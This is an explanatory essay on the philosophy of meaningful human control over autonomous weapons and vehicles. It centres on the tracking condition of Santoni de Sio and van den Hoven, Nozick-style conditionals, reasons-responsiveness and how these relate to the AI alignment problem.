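# Meaningful human control's tracking condition and the AI alignment problem

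## Meaningful human control: origins and basic ideas

Meaningful human control is the kind of control over an autonomous system that keeps people morally responsible for what the system does. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without human intervention. Philosophers have since applied it to self-driving cars and other automated systems. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, developed a detailed account of such control. One half of their account, the tracking condition, requires a system's behaviour to vary with people's moral reasons. This looks much like what AI researchers call alignment, which raises the question of whether the two demands are the same.

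### The weapons debate

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered public debate through Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons through policy and law. In March 2012 it called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) made the ban part of a broader demand that international law oblige states to keep each individual attack under meaningful human control. The British government had already promised parliament that its weapons would always remain under human control. Thomas Nash, the organisation's director, welcomed the promise but told reporters, in IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines*, that unless ministers explained it the country risked "sleepwalking into an acceptance of fully autonomous weapons". The adjective "meaningful" is needed because any government can keep a promise of "control" if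 it may decide for itself what counts as control.

Campaigners wanted the principle to address several worries. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) sort these into three kinds in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

The first is unlawful killing. The laws of armed conflict require attackers to distinguish combatants from non-combatants, use proportionate force, and resort to violence only when militarily necessary. Critics doubted that robots of the near future could make such distinctions, and expected more wrongs and crimes if armies delegated the task to them. This prediction could prove false if the technology improves.

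The second worry is that it is wrong in principle to let a machine decide whether a human being lives or dies, however well it decides. The Holy See has taken this position. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to UN delegates, likewise describes life-and-death decisions as a power that only humans have held until now.

The third is the responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Suppose an armed drone, once activated, picks its own target and kills civilians by mistake. The commander who sent it did not choose those people. The programmers finished their work long before and may have been unable to foresee the situation. Nobody can put the drone on trial either. Civilian machines raise the same problem. In 2016, a driver died in a car in autonomous mode after its software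 mistook a large white truck for the sky.

A legislature could formally close the responsibility gap by making someone liable for the harm, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think this works only up to a point. Some forms of liability require only a causal link between a person and a harm, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Convicting a person who lacked these would be unfair, and prosecutors might struggle to do it. If that is right, someone must have real control before the harm happens, because rules about blame cannot make up for its absence afterwards.

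The idea spread quickly through the UN. Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, told the Human Rights Council that human beings should "in one way or another" keep meaningful control over weapons of war, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. States then discussed the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular types of arms. Denmark said that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control, and by November 2015 nine states had called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons.

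The phrase was widely accepted before there was much agreement on its meaning. Article 36 had spoken of control over individual attacks, but other speakers dropped those words. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* pointed out that the object of control might then be the weapon system, its critical functions or the single attack. The choice matters in practice, because a commander who releases a weapon over an area for a week controls the weapon in one sense but in another controls none of its attacks. Article 36's *UK government* records that the British government eventually conceded that working definitions of autonomous weapons and of "human control" were an essential first step for the talks due in 2017. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from the same complaint, that policy-makers and engineers had a principle many of them accepted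 but no theory from which to derive a regulation or a design guideline.

### The UN talks in late 2026

Governments have still not settled the matter. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a treaty. Farge (2026) reported for Reuters, in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules at a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The delegates gave their expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), they put off deciding whether the instrument will be legally binding.

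The wording has shifted too. The negotiators now write of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December 2025, the measures that should secure it include:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
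- mission parameters that the weapon cannot significantly change without human intervention;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time.

The same draft contains the principle that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. A later draft, from July 2026, keeps the requirement of human judgement and control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states not to lose the detail of this requirement in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

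Groups disagree about how much the change of phrase matters. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, regards the two expressions as interchangeable. Its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked for an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack such control. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a draft of November 2024 had included a ban of this kind on using them; the draft of December 2025 has only the positive duty. Other groups do care about the word. The organisers of an event beside the September 2026 session put "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title, and the Red Cross kept asking for "meaningful human control" after the November conference. None of these texts defines the concept under either name. The December draft lists precautions, which a military lawyer can use, but it does not specify what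 they are meant to secure or how to tell when they have secured it.

### Why a human in the loop is not enough

Article 36 early on rejected the obvious definition of meaningful human control, that a person must be "in the loop" to approve before the weapon can fire. It told members of parliament in a briefing that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer tells them to (Article 36, 2015). Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a similar example from the defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, of an operator whose whole task is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on.

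The operator's press is a cause of the shot, which would not happen without it. But the operator would press whatever the light stood for, whether a tank, an ambulance or a wiring fault, because the operator knows nothing about the target and has no other option.

More information would not always help. A person may be able to influence one part of a chain of events while the morally important part lies elsewhere. For example, an officer might choose when to strike after software has already selected the target. A person may also act deliberately and substantially affect the outcome, yet be unable to respond well under pressure, or mistaken about what the machine can do. The UN draft touches on a related problem by calling on states to reduce automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output over their own judgement.

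Scholars have proposed various remedies. Some argue that NATO's existing targeting procedures, in which officers plan an attack and choose the means in advance, already preserve meaningful control. Others would require a human decision close in time to each attack. Still others would train commanders better or make programmers more aware of their moral responsibility. The first two proposals differ over whether humans exercise control when they plan an attack or close to the moment it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that any of these measures might prove necessary or sufficient, but they see no way to judge between them without first knowing what control is. They also hold that a highly autonomous machine can be under human control, which would make no sense if control simply meant operating the machine directly.

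### Guidance control

They took their account of control from the philosophy of free will, where philosophers debate what control people need over their actions to be responsible for them. Incompatibilists think that responsibility requires a power to act independently of ordinary causes such as genes, upbringing and circumstance. Some believe that humans have this power, while others deny it and conclude that nobody is ever morally responsible. Compatibilists think that a person can be responsible even if causes explain everything she does.

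Early compatibilists such as Hobbes and Hume held that an action is free when it comes from the agent's own desires and intentions and nobody forces her to do it. Later compatibilists consider this too broad, because the acts of a person with a serious mental disorder may also come from her own desires. The button-pressing operator poses the same problem for a theory of weapons, because the operator's intentional act causes the shot but is not enough for meaningful control. Present-day compatibilists say that freedom also requires rational control, the capacity to act in light of reasons.

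Compatibilism also suits the purpose because it leaves open that people remain responsible for what they do through machines. If responsibility depended on a special power that only humans possess, any decision handed to a machine might seem to fall outside human responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not try to prove compatibilism true, and they give a reader who rejects it little reason to accept what they build on it. But someone who thinks that nobody is ever responsible for anything should not see a new responsibility gap when people hand decisions to machines.

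They adopt the theory of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who published it in 1998 and called the relevant kind of control "guidance control". A person has guidance control over an action when the mechanism that leads to it is her own and is moderately reasons-responsive. The mechanism is the process behind the action, such as ordinary deliberation. It is reasons-responsive if it is disposed to produce a different action when there is sufficient reason to act differently. To be moderately reasons-responsive, the agent must be able to recognise strong reasons and act on them across a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, but not necessarily in every circumstance.

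An agoraphobe fails the first part when her phobia stops her from acting on a reason she recognises. Suppose she sees someone in the street whom she could rescue without serious risk. She accepts that she has a strong moral reason to go out, but her phobia keeps her indoors. Powerful drugs, some brain lesions and coercive threats can excuse people on similar grounds.

The test concerns what the mechanism would do if the reasons were different. It does not require that the agent could have brought about those different circumstances. A mechanism can have the right disposition even if the occasion to show it never comes, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. This makes the test easier to transfer to engineered systems, because one can ask how a mechanism would behave under other conditions whether it consists of neurons or software.

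A brainwashed person can respond to reasons, weighing considerations competently and changing course when they change, and still lack guidance control, because somebody else put the mechanism in her and she has reason not to regard it as hers. For Fischer and Ravizza, a mechanism becomes the agent's own when she takes responsibility for it. To do so, she has to believe, on suitable evidence, that her decisions have effects in the world and that other people may respond to her morally because of them.

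Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She knows that the procedure is random, and she cannot blame the coin for the result. The coin does not respond to any reasons, and she must answer for her decision to rely on it. People who deploy an autonomous machine are in a somewhat similar position, except that they may understand the machine much less well than she understands the coin.

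### Tracking, tracing and alignment

Fischer and Ravizza wrote about the mind of a single person. To apply their ideas to a drone, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on philosophers such as Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argue that human thinking can extend into tools and surroundings outside the head. If so, the mechanism through which people act can be a whole system, made up of the machine (the AI component) and its operators, designers, rules and surroundings.

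Reasons-responsiveness becomes the tracking condition, which requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant moral reasons of humans and with the relevant facts. Ownership becomes the tracing condition, which requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand it and recognise that they are responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present both conditions as necessary for meaningful human control, however many layers of software separate a human from the final effect.

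Suppose engineers improve the computer in the example of the operator at the button, so that the light goes on only when the commander would have good moral reason to fire. The shots now vary with human reasons, but only because the computer has improved. The operator knows no more than before and still presses the button by reflex.

Alignment researchers seem to be trying to build machines that reliably behave in this way. The alignment problem is how to make an AI try to do what people want or, in a more ambitious version, act in accordance with what is good or right. It is hard because the people who train an AI cannot simply write their intentions into it, and it may learn to pursue something else. If a machine must respond to its operators' moral reasons before they have meaningful control over it, does this requirement assume what alignment researchers are still trying to achieve?

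## What the tracking condition requires

Whether human control presupposes an aligned machine depends on what the tracking condition requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say a decision-making system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Almost every phrase in this definition adds a separate requirement.

"Responsive" means, as in guidance control, that behaviour varies with reasons. If a weapon does what its commander wants but would have done the same had she wanted the opposite, it does not respond to her reasons.

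The phrase "demonstrably and verifiably" adds a requirement for evidence. Fischer and Ravizza's account of reasons-responsiveness has no such requirement, since a person can be responsive to reasons even if nobody has checked. Under the 2018 wording, a system that would respond perfectly still fails the condition if nobody can show that it would. This is sensible in a design requirement, because a regulator needs some basis for approving a system. But it makes the condition depend on what people know about the system as well as on the system itself, so a better testing method could bring a system under meaningful human control without changing the system. Whether such a method exists for trained models is a hard question.

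The phrase "human moral reasons" limits the reasons to those of human beings, but does not specify which human beings or whether their reasons must be good.

Deciding which reasons are "relevant in the circumstances" requires moral judgement, because it means deciding which norms the system should follow. Two people can therefore accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a self-driving car meets it, for example if one thinks the car need only respond to the written traffic rules and the other includes the unwritten conventions that drivers follow. The required degree of responsiveness also varies. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a care robot should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. They also think that a car can be under meaningful human control even if it cannot comply with the laws of war.

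### Nozick's two conditionals

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge to make "responsive" more precise. Philosophers had traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier produced counterexamples in 1963. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use a counterexample set at Wimbledon, adapted from Jonathan Dancy.

A viewer is watching a final in which Federer is about to beat Nadal. She goes to the kitchen for a coffee, comes back to see Federer serving at match point, switches off the television and concludes that he is this year's champion. But rain had stopped play while she was away, and the BBC was showing last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. Play later resumes and Federer wins. Her belief is true and she has good grounds for it, but she does not know that he is the champion.

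Nozick's diagnosis is that her belief does not depend on the result in the right way. For someone to know a proposition P, it must be true and she must believe it, but two further conditions must also hold:

- if P were false, she would not believe it;
- if P were true, she would believe it.

The viewer's belief fails the condition for when P is false. If Federer had lost after the rain, she would still believe he had won, because she would have watched the same recording. A belief that meets both conditions tracks the truth, as the mercury in a thermometer follows the temperature of a room.

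These are subjunctive conditionals, which concern what would happen if things were different. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees will have a perfect record of readings as long as the room stays at 20 degrees. It fails the conditionals because it would still show 20 if someone turned up the heating.

The same test applies to a machine if we replace the believer with a method of finding things out. Suppose a military officer uses a detection system to learn whether there are children at a target. The system tracks this fact if it would not report children when there were none, and would report them when there were some. Engineers call a breach of the first conditional a false alarm and a breach of the second a miss. Both conditionals are needed. A detector that always reports children never misses any, and one that never reports them never raises a false alarm, but the officer could learn nothing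 from either.

### From reasons and facts to actions

A system that detects children reliably might still attack them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require a dual tracking relation. The beliefs that people form by using the system must follow the facts, and the system's behaviour must follow people's moral reasons. If the people at the target turned out to be young men carrying explosives rather than children, the commander's reasons might change, and the system's behaviour would then have to change accordingly.

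One can write this as a function from reasons and facts to actions. Let *r* stand for the relevant moral reasons, *w* for the relevant facts, and *A(r, w)* for the action that those reasons support given those facts. Let *m(w)* be the system's picture of the facts, and *f(r, m(w))* the action that it takes on the basis of that picture. Perfect tracking would mean that

*f(r, m(w)) = A(r, w)*

for every relevant combination of reasons and facts. The equation can fail because *m(w)* is wrong, as when a drone mistakes children for soldiers. It can also fail because *f* selects the wrong action from a correct picture, as when the drone recognises the children but its software gives them no weight.

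No real system achieves this every time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not want to exclude machine-learning systems merely because they are probabilistic, so they allow a "reasonable threshold" of reliability, which depends on the purpose. In terms of the function, the two sides must match in at least some share *t* of the relevant situations, though they do not propose a value for *t*.

The overall share of cases in which a system acts correctly can be misleading. Suppose an autonomous weapon meets 1,000 vehicles, of which 990 are legitimate targets and ten are ambulances. A weapon that fires at everything acts correctly in 99 per cent of cases, yet it destroys every ambulance and does not respond to reasons at all. Nozick's conditionals guard against this mistake because they test separately whether the weapon fires at targets and whether it spares ambulances. It makes sense to set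 separate thresholds for the two as well, with a stricter one where an error would kill people whom the weapon should spare.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a military example in which a mistake about the facts also prevents a system from following people's reasons. In their account, the British navy's Goalkeeper, an automatic gun that defends ships against missiles, classified an incoming Exocet as friendly during the Falklands war. The Exocet was a French missile, and France was an ally, but Argentina had fired this one. The story is historically doubtful, since the Royal Navy seems to have fitted Goalkeeper to its ships only after that war, but it still works as an illustration. The system tracked whether a missile was of a type that allies usually used, while the commanders' reasons depended on who had fired it. These properties normally went together, so the error would show only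 when an enemy used an allied type of missile. Because *m(w)* was wrong, the system could not act on the commanders' reason for having the gun, which was to stop enemy missiles, even if it followed its instructions perfectly.

### Right answers from the wrong property

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's best-known example is a machine-learning system that learns to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies by checking for snow in the background, because the wolves in its training photos mostly stood on snow and the huskies did not. For the system to track the animals themselves, they require that it would classify wolves, but not huskies, as wolves in a great variety of possible situations, with or without snow on the ground.

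An example with invented numbers shows how far a test score can differ from tracking. A classifier answers "wolf" whenever it detects snow and "husky" otherwise. It classifies three sets of 100 photos, each with 50 wolves and 50 huskies.

| Test photos | Wolves on snow / on grass | Huskies on snow / on grass | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 48 / 2 | 2 / 48 | 96 |
| Backgrounds swapped | 2 / 48 | 48 / 2 | 4 |
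| Backgrounds evenly mixed | 25 / 25 | 25 / 25 | 50 |

The classifier scores 96 per cent on photos like those it learned from, which passes a threshold of 95. It gets almost everything wrong when the backgrounds are swapped, and does no better than chance when the backgrounds are unrelated to the animals. The classifier is the same in all three rows, but its score of 96 depends on the correlation between animals and backgrounds in the photos. The conditionals break that correlation, because they concern what the classifier would answer if the animal were different and the snow remained.

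The original experiment was less dramatic than this or the 2018 retelling, in which the classifier "unfailingly" sorts new pictures. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photos, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had some training in machine learning. Eight answers were right, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. Even after seeing these mistakes, ten students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and only 12 mentioned the snow or the background as something it might be using. After the researchers showed them which parts of each image had influenced the answer, 25 mentioned the snow or the background, and only three still trusted the classifier.

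The same paper also describes an unstaged case. A classifier trained to separate posts in a Christian discussion group from posts in an atheist one scored 94.0 per cent on further posts from the same collection. On websites about the same two subjects it scored 57.3 per cent, not much better than chance. The posts contained headers and authors' names that revealed the group, and these clues were useless elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues then trained a second version after removing many such clues. Its score fell to 88.6 per cent on the posts but rose to 69.0 per cent on the websites. Anyone choosing by the score on the posts would have picked the classifier that tracked the subject less well. Many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers for this task with the same defect.

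Neither classifier's task involved moral reasons, but a weapon that recognises ambulances by some feature of the local roads would have the same fault. If it did well in trials on those roads, its commander would have no warning of the fault.

### Tracking as a property of the whole system

In the examples so far, the fault lay in the machine. In a footnote, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which whether a system tracks the facts depends on the people using it. An aircraft's fuel gauge always shows ten per cent more fuel than is in the tank. The old crew know this, so when the gauge shows 5,500 kilograms, they conclude that they have 5,000. A new crew who haven't been told will believe that they have 5,500.

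Both crews use the same gauge, and its reading covaries perfectly with the fuel level. But only the old crew's beliefs follow that level, so only the old crew and the gauge together form a system that tracks it. An airline could therefore break the tracking relation by changing the roster, without touching the aircraft. It could restore the relation by recalibrating the gauge or by telling the new crew about the error. So designers can improve tracking by changing a machine's surroundings as well as the machine itself.

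Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, likewise apply the tracking condition to what they call the human-AI system, in which people and algorithms interact. They point out that tracking is selective. Just as a thermometer's mercury should not move when only the humidity changes, a system under meaningful human control should ignore differences that have no moral relevance. They also ask whether the condition implies that every AI system must itself be morally sensitive.

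In another footnote, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that their account is demanding because the system must track the moral and legal reasons that matter in its context, but less demanding than some rival accounts because the system needs no general capacity for moral understanding. A car that brakes for pedestrians whenever there is moral reason to brake can satisfy the condition on the road even if it cannot tell a lie from a promise. In the notation above, *f* has to give the right results for the relevant reasons and facts, but the machine need not know why they are right.

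### Covariation and acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that deploying autonomous weapons would be wrong even if the weapons made moral decisions as well as human soldiers do, because the weapons cannot act for the right reasons. They compared such a weapon to a sociopathic soldier who obeys all the rules about whom he may attack but does not see his victims' suffering as a reason for anything. Many people would be uneasy about sending him to war, even though his conduct would be faultless.

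The argument's two main premises are that people who decide matters of life and death in war must act for the right reasons, and that machines cannot act for reasons at all. Two of the three philosophers, Purves and Jenkins, defend the second premise in a later paper with Skerker, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They argue that acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness.

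They also concede that a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either, so if most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* goes further and argues that weapons incapable of acting for the wrong reasons are preferable to ordinary troops, who will probably act for the right ones but may not. On this view, a concern about motives would favour human soldiers only if the soldiers were ideal. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, rejects the 2015 argument as unsound.

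Even if the argument succeeds, it does not refute the tracking condition. The condition requires the system to respond to human reasons, and a machine can help with that without having reasons of its own, just as a thermometer can track the temperature without understanding heat. Fischer and Ravizza required a responsible agent to recognise reasons as well as react to them, but in a system made up of people and machines, the people can recognise them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also deny that meaningful human control is enough to make an action right, so they can agree that a weapon under perfect control might still be one that nobody should use.

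A commander may have good general reasons for attacking enemy fighters in an area, but when the weapon selects one particular man, nobody considers whether to kill him. Skerker and colleagues argue that this wrongs him. They say soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to opponents who can reason morally and understand the value of human life. They think a machine cannot understand that value because it has no projects of its own and no sense of its own mortality. If they are right, no degree of covariation would make up for that lack of understanding. But their objection concerns the respect that fighters owe one another, and a commander could fail to show that respect while having complete control of her weapon.

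In practice, a machine without moral understanding might not covary with moral reasons widely enough. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also argued that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, and that a programmed machine can only follow such a list. The argument is weaker against machines that learn from examples, since nobody has to write the rules down for them. But such a machine may learn a pattern that agrees with moral judgement only in cases like its examples, just as snow agreed with "wolf". Moral understanding helps people in unfamiliar situations because they know what the usual signs indicate. For instance, they can see that a white flag hung out to dry does not mean surrender. A machine with a narrow task may not need this ability, but the more varied the situations it has to handle, the more likely it is to need something similar.

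### Which possible situations count

How varied the situations must be is the least settled part of the definition. Philosophers commonly judge what would happen if P were false by considering the possible situations that are most like the actual one except that P is false, an approach developed by David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker. The results depend on what "most like" means. For example, suppose the animal in a photo of a wolf on snow had not been a wolf. The classifier would have wrongly answered "wolf" if the most similar alternative is a husky in the same spot, but it would have been right if that alternative is a typical husky photo from the same collection, with grass in the background.

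Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid this problem by requiring the right answer across "a great variety" of possible situations. This is stricter than considering only the nearest situations, and closer to Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that a person respond to reasons in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. Somebody still has to choose the range. Engineers might reasonably choose the conditions a machine is likely to meet, but in war the enemy partly decides what those are. If a weapon recognises tanks by their outline, enemy crews who find this out will change the outline, and a situation that was rare in testing will become common. Likelihood is also a poor guide when some situations matter much more than others. A weapon might encounter a hospital ship only once in a war, but how it behaved then would matter a great deal.

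Some well-known objections to Nozick's theory of knowledge do not count against the tracking condition. Ernest Sosa describes someone who drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of a tall building. He seems to know that it will soon be in the basement, yet if it had snagged on the way down, he would still believe that it had arrived. This suggests that people can know things without tracking them. A theory of control can accept this and still require tracking. An operator who would believe that a weapon had disarmed itself even if it had not is poorly placed to control it, and probably needs an indicator light. The light could also fail, which is one more reason for the condition to set a threshold rather than demand perfection.

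Other objections to Nozick's theory do carry over. Saul Kripke used an example about barns to show that, on this theory, a person can track one fact without tracking another that follows from it. Suppose a detection system always recognises ambulances marked with a red cross, but also mistakes plain white vans for ambulances. It tracks whether a marked ambulance is present, because it would never report one if there were none. Although every marked ambulance is an ambulance, the system does not track whether an ambulance is present, because it might report one when there was only a van. An engineer who has shown that a system tracks a specific fact therefore cannot assume that it also tracks the more general one, and has to test each fact on which someone's moral reasons depend.

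Nozick also had to specify which method of forming beliefs a person was using. His example was a grandmother who sees that her grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her he was fine, so she would believe he was well in either case. Nozick thought she still knows he is well, because if he were ill she would be relying on what people told her instead of her eyes. The version with the detection system also holds the method constant, but it can be unclear what counts as the same method. Suppose a drone hands over to a human pilot whenever fog blocks its camera's view. In fog, the system may respond to reasons very well if the handover is part of the method, but it does not respond at all if only the automatic mode counts. Since tracking is a property of the whole system, it seems right to include the handover, but then the evidence must also cover how well pilots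 cope when they suddenly have to take control.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that designers state the range of situations. Car engineers already define an "operational design domain", the road layouts, weather and other conditions in which an automated driving system can function. The human driver is responsible outside that domain. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would add a moral boundary, so that the domain covers only situations in which the system both can and ought to operate. A hammer, for example, can be used as a weapon but ought to be used on nails.

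A stated domain gives the threshold something definite to apply to. The system can also reasonably lack general moral understanding, since it has to respond only to the reasons that arise within the domain. However, somebody or something must notice when the system has left its domain, so the system as a whole has to track that too. Designers could also draw the boundary to suit the machine. For example, the husky classifier makes no mistakes if its domain contains only wolves on snow and huskies on grass. For the tracking condition to exclude anything, designers have to choose the domain based on where people will use the system and what could go wrong there, before they know how well it performs.

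## Whose reasons, and which kind of reasons

Even within a well-chosen domain, we need to know whose reasons are relevant before we can judge whether a system responds to them. The tracking condition requires only that the reasons be human, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think people must settle the rest case by case, by looking at the system, the chain of command and the circumstances. So a system can override its operator and still be under meaningful human control, as long as it sufficiently tracks the reasons of someone else along the chain, such as a designer or a legislator.

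### Near and distant reasons

A single movement of a car can reflect many human reasons. *Meaningful human control as reason‑responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) arranges these reasons on a scale by how closely they influence what a system does.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio started from a model in traffic psychology. In 1985 John Michon divided a driver's task into strategic planning, such as choosing a destination; tactical manoeuvring, such as overtaking; and operational control, which means steering and braking. They think the standard an engineer might use, that a driver controls a car if it responds to her at any of these levels, is too weak to keep people safe or responsible. By that standard, she would be in control merely because the car was heading for the right town, however it drove on the way.

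Mecacci and Santoni de Sio found a richer account in the philosophy of action. A driver steers right to leave the motorway, leaves it to get home, and goes home early to sleep well before work. All of these reasons explain the turn. In a comparison associated with Donald Davidson, the explanation can stretch or shrink like an accordion, depending on how many reasons it includes. Following Joseph Raz, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also count social norms as reasons, because norms shape people's plans much as plans shape their movements.

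| Reason | Place on the scale | Who typically holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Steer right now | Nearest | Driver |
| Leave the motorway at this exit | Near | Driver |
| Get home safely | Distant | Driver or passenger |
| Obey traffic law, help the injured | Most distant | Legislators, society |

Distant reasons usually lie further from the action in time and are more complex. A plan to get home, for example, consists of many smaller intentions. Whether a reason is near or distant depends only on its order relative to other reasons. If a vehicle on Mars responded with a 14-minute delay to an operator's intention to avoid a crater, that intention would still be the nearest one. People can also have distant reasons without near ones, as when a train passenger plans to reach a city but has no intentions about braking.

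A car can track near reasons and fail to track distant ones. The Tesla in the fatal crash of 2016 had a driver-assistance system that required the driver to stay alert and ready to take over. If he had braked in time, the car would have stopped, so it responded well to his near reasons. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car failed to respond to that intention. Its sensors missed the lorry, and it could not recognise that the driver was not going to step in, although he had not touched the controls for a long time. If it had recognised this, it could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can increase human control if it makes a system respond better to people's distant reasons.

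They illustrate how engineers might use the scale with two rules:

1. Respond to a near reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distant one.
2. Among the reasons that rule 1 allows, respond to the nearest.

In one example, Lucy is driving by hand on a foggy night. She intends to go straight on, but the car steers round a wreck in her lane that she has not seen, because her plan is to get home safely. John arrives at the same spot on autopilot. He knows he ought to stop and help, but he is tired, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The car disables his controls, pulls over and calls the emergency services. It overrides both his near intention to accelerate and his plan to go home, because the legal duty to rescue people lies further out on the scale.

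John does not control his car at that moment. If anyone has meaningful human control over it, it is the people who made the law. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not advocate cars like John's, and they point out that other rules could give drivers more freedom.

Their two rules treat more distant reasons as more important, which is not always right. Suppose a government required all cars to lock their doors and drive to a police station whenever a known dissident got in. That requirement would lie at the far end of the scale, so a car that followed the two rules would obey it against the passenger's wishes. The scale helps designers list reasons and see who holds them, but they need some other basis for deciding which reasons should prevail. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept this and say that reasonable people may disagree on the question.

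### The commander with the wrong reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knows that her autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict, but uses it for an unlawful attack anyway and gains the military advantage she wanted. They hold that this system meets both the tracking and tracing conditions. The weapon does not respond to some important moral reasons, but it does respond to "the (wrong) relevant moral reasons" of the person who deploys it, and to the features of the surroundings that matter to her. In a footnote they add that meaningful human control is no safeguard against evil controllers.

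They have an understandable motive for this verdict. The attack was deliberate and the commander is clearly culpable. If they said she lacked control, a theory meant to prevent responsibility gaps would seem to excuse people who knowingly choose indiscriminate weapons.

But the verdict fits badly with their own definition, which requires a system to respond to the moral reasons *relevant in the circumstances*. The most relevant moral reason here is surely that the attack will kill civilians, and the weapon does not respond to it. In the notation used earlier, let *c* stand for the commander's own reasons and *n* for the reasons that really count. The weapon may carry out *A(c, w)*, which is to attack, even though *A(n, w)* is to hold fire. It therefore tracks the relevant reasons only if the definition uses *c* rather than *n*.

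Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with critics that current weapons are likely to fail the tracking condition, because they cannot track the reasoning that international law requires. A law-abiding commander who overestimated such a weapon would therefore lack control of it. Oddly, if she stopped caring about the law, the same weapon, unchanged, would start to meet the tracking condition.

It is also doubtful whether the weapon tracks even the commander's own reasons, since tracking concerns what a system would do if the reasons were different. If she had wanted to spare the civilians, the weapon could not have spared them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the commander is part of the system, and that if she had cared about the civilians she would not have launched the weapon. That is true only up to the launch. If a school bus enters the area an hour later and she cannot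 recall the weapon, her reasons no longer affect what it does. If responsiveness at the moment of launch were enough, even a landmine would track the reasons of the soldier who laid it.

Fischer and Ravizza's theory suggests a simpler explanation of her guilt. They require a capacity to respond to reasons, which a person can have without using. A murderer who deliberates coolly can recognise the reasons against killing, so people may blame him for ignoring them. The commander had the same capacity when she decided to launch. She therefore had guidance control over that decision and is responsible for it, even if the weapon was not under meaningful human control afterwards.

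### Motivating and normative reasons

Much of the difficulty with the commander arises because the word "reasons" is ambiguous in the tracking condition, as Veluwenkamp (2022) pointed out. A motivating reason is the consideration a person acts on. Davidson held that it consists of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a consideration that really counts for or against an action, and most philosophers take it to be a fact.

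In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida's motivating reason for taking an umbrella to work is that she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it is not going to rain, she has no normative reason to take it, although she thinks she does. People can also be wrong about what counts as a reason, even when they have the facts right.

Both kinds of reason occur at every point on the scale from near to distant. A driver can be wrong about whether this turn leads to the exit, and also about whether going to bed early will help her at work. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe the scale by listing intentions, plans, norms and values. Veluwenkamp objects that none of these is strictly a reason, and that designers need to know which of them to track, because a person can intend something she has good reason not to do.

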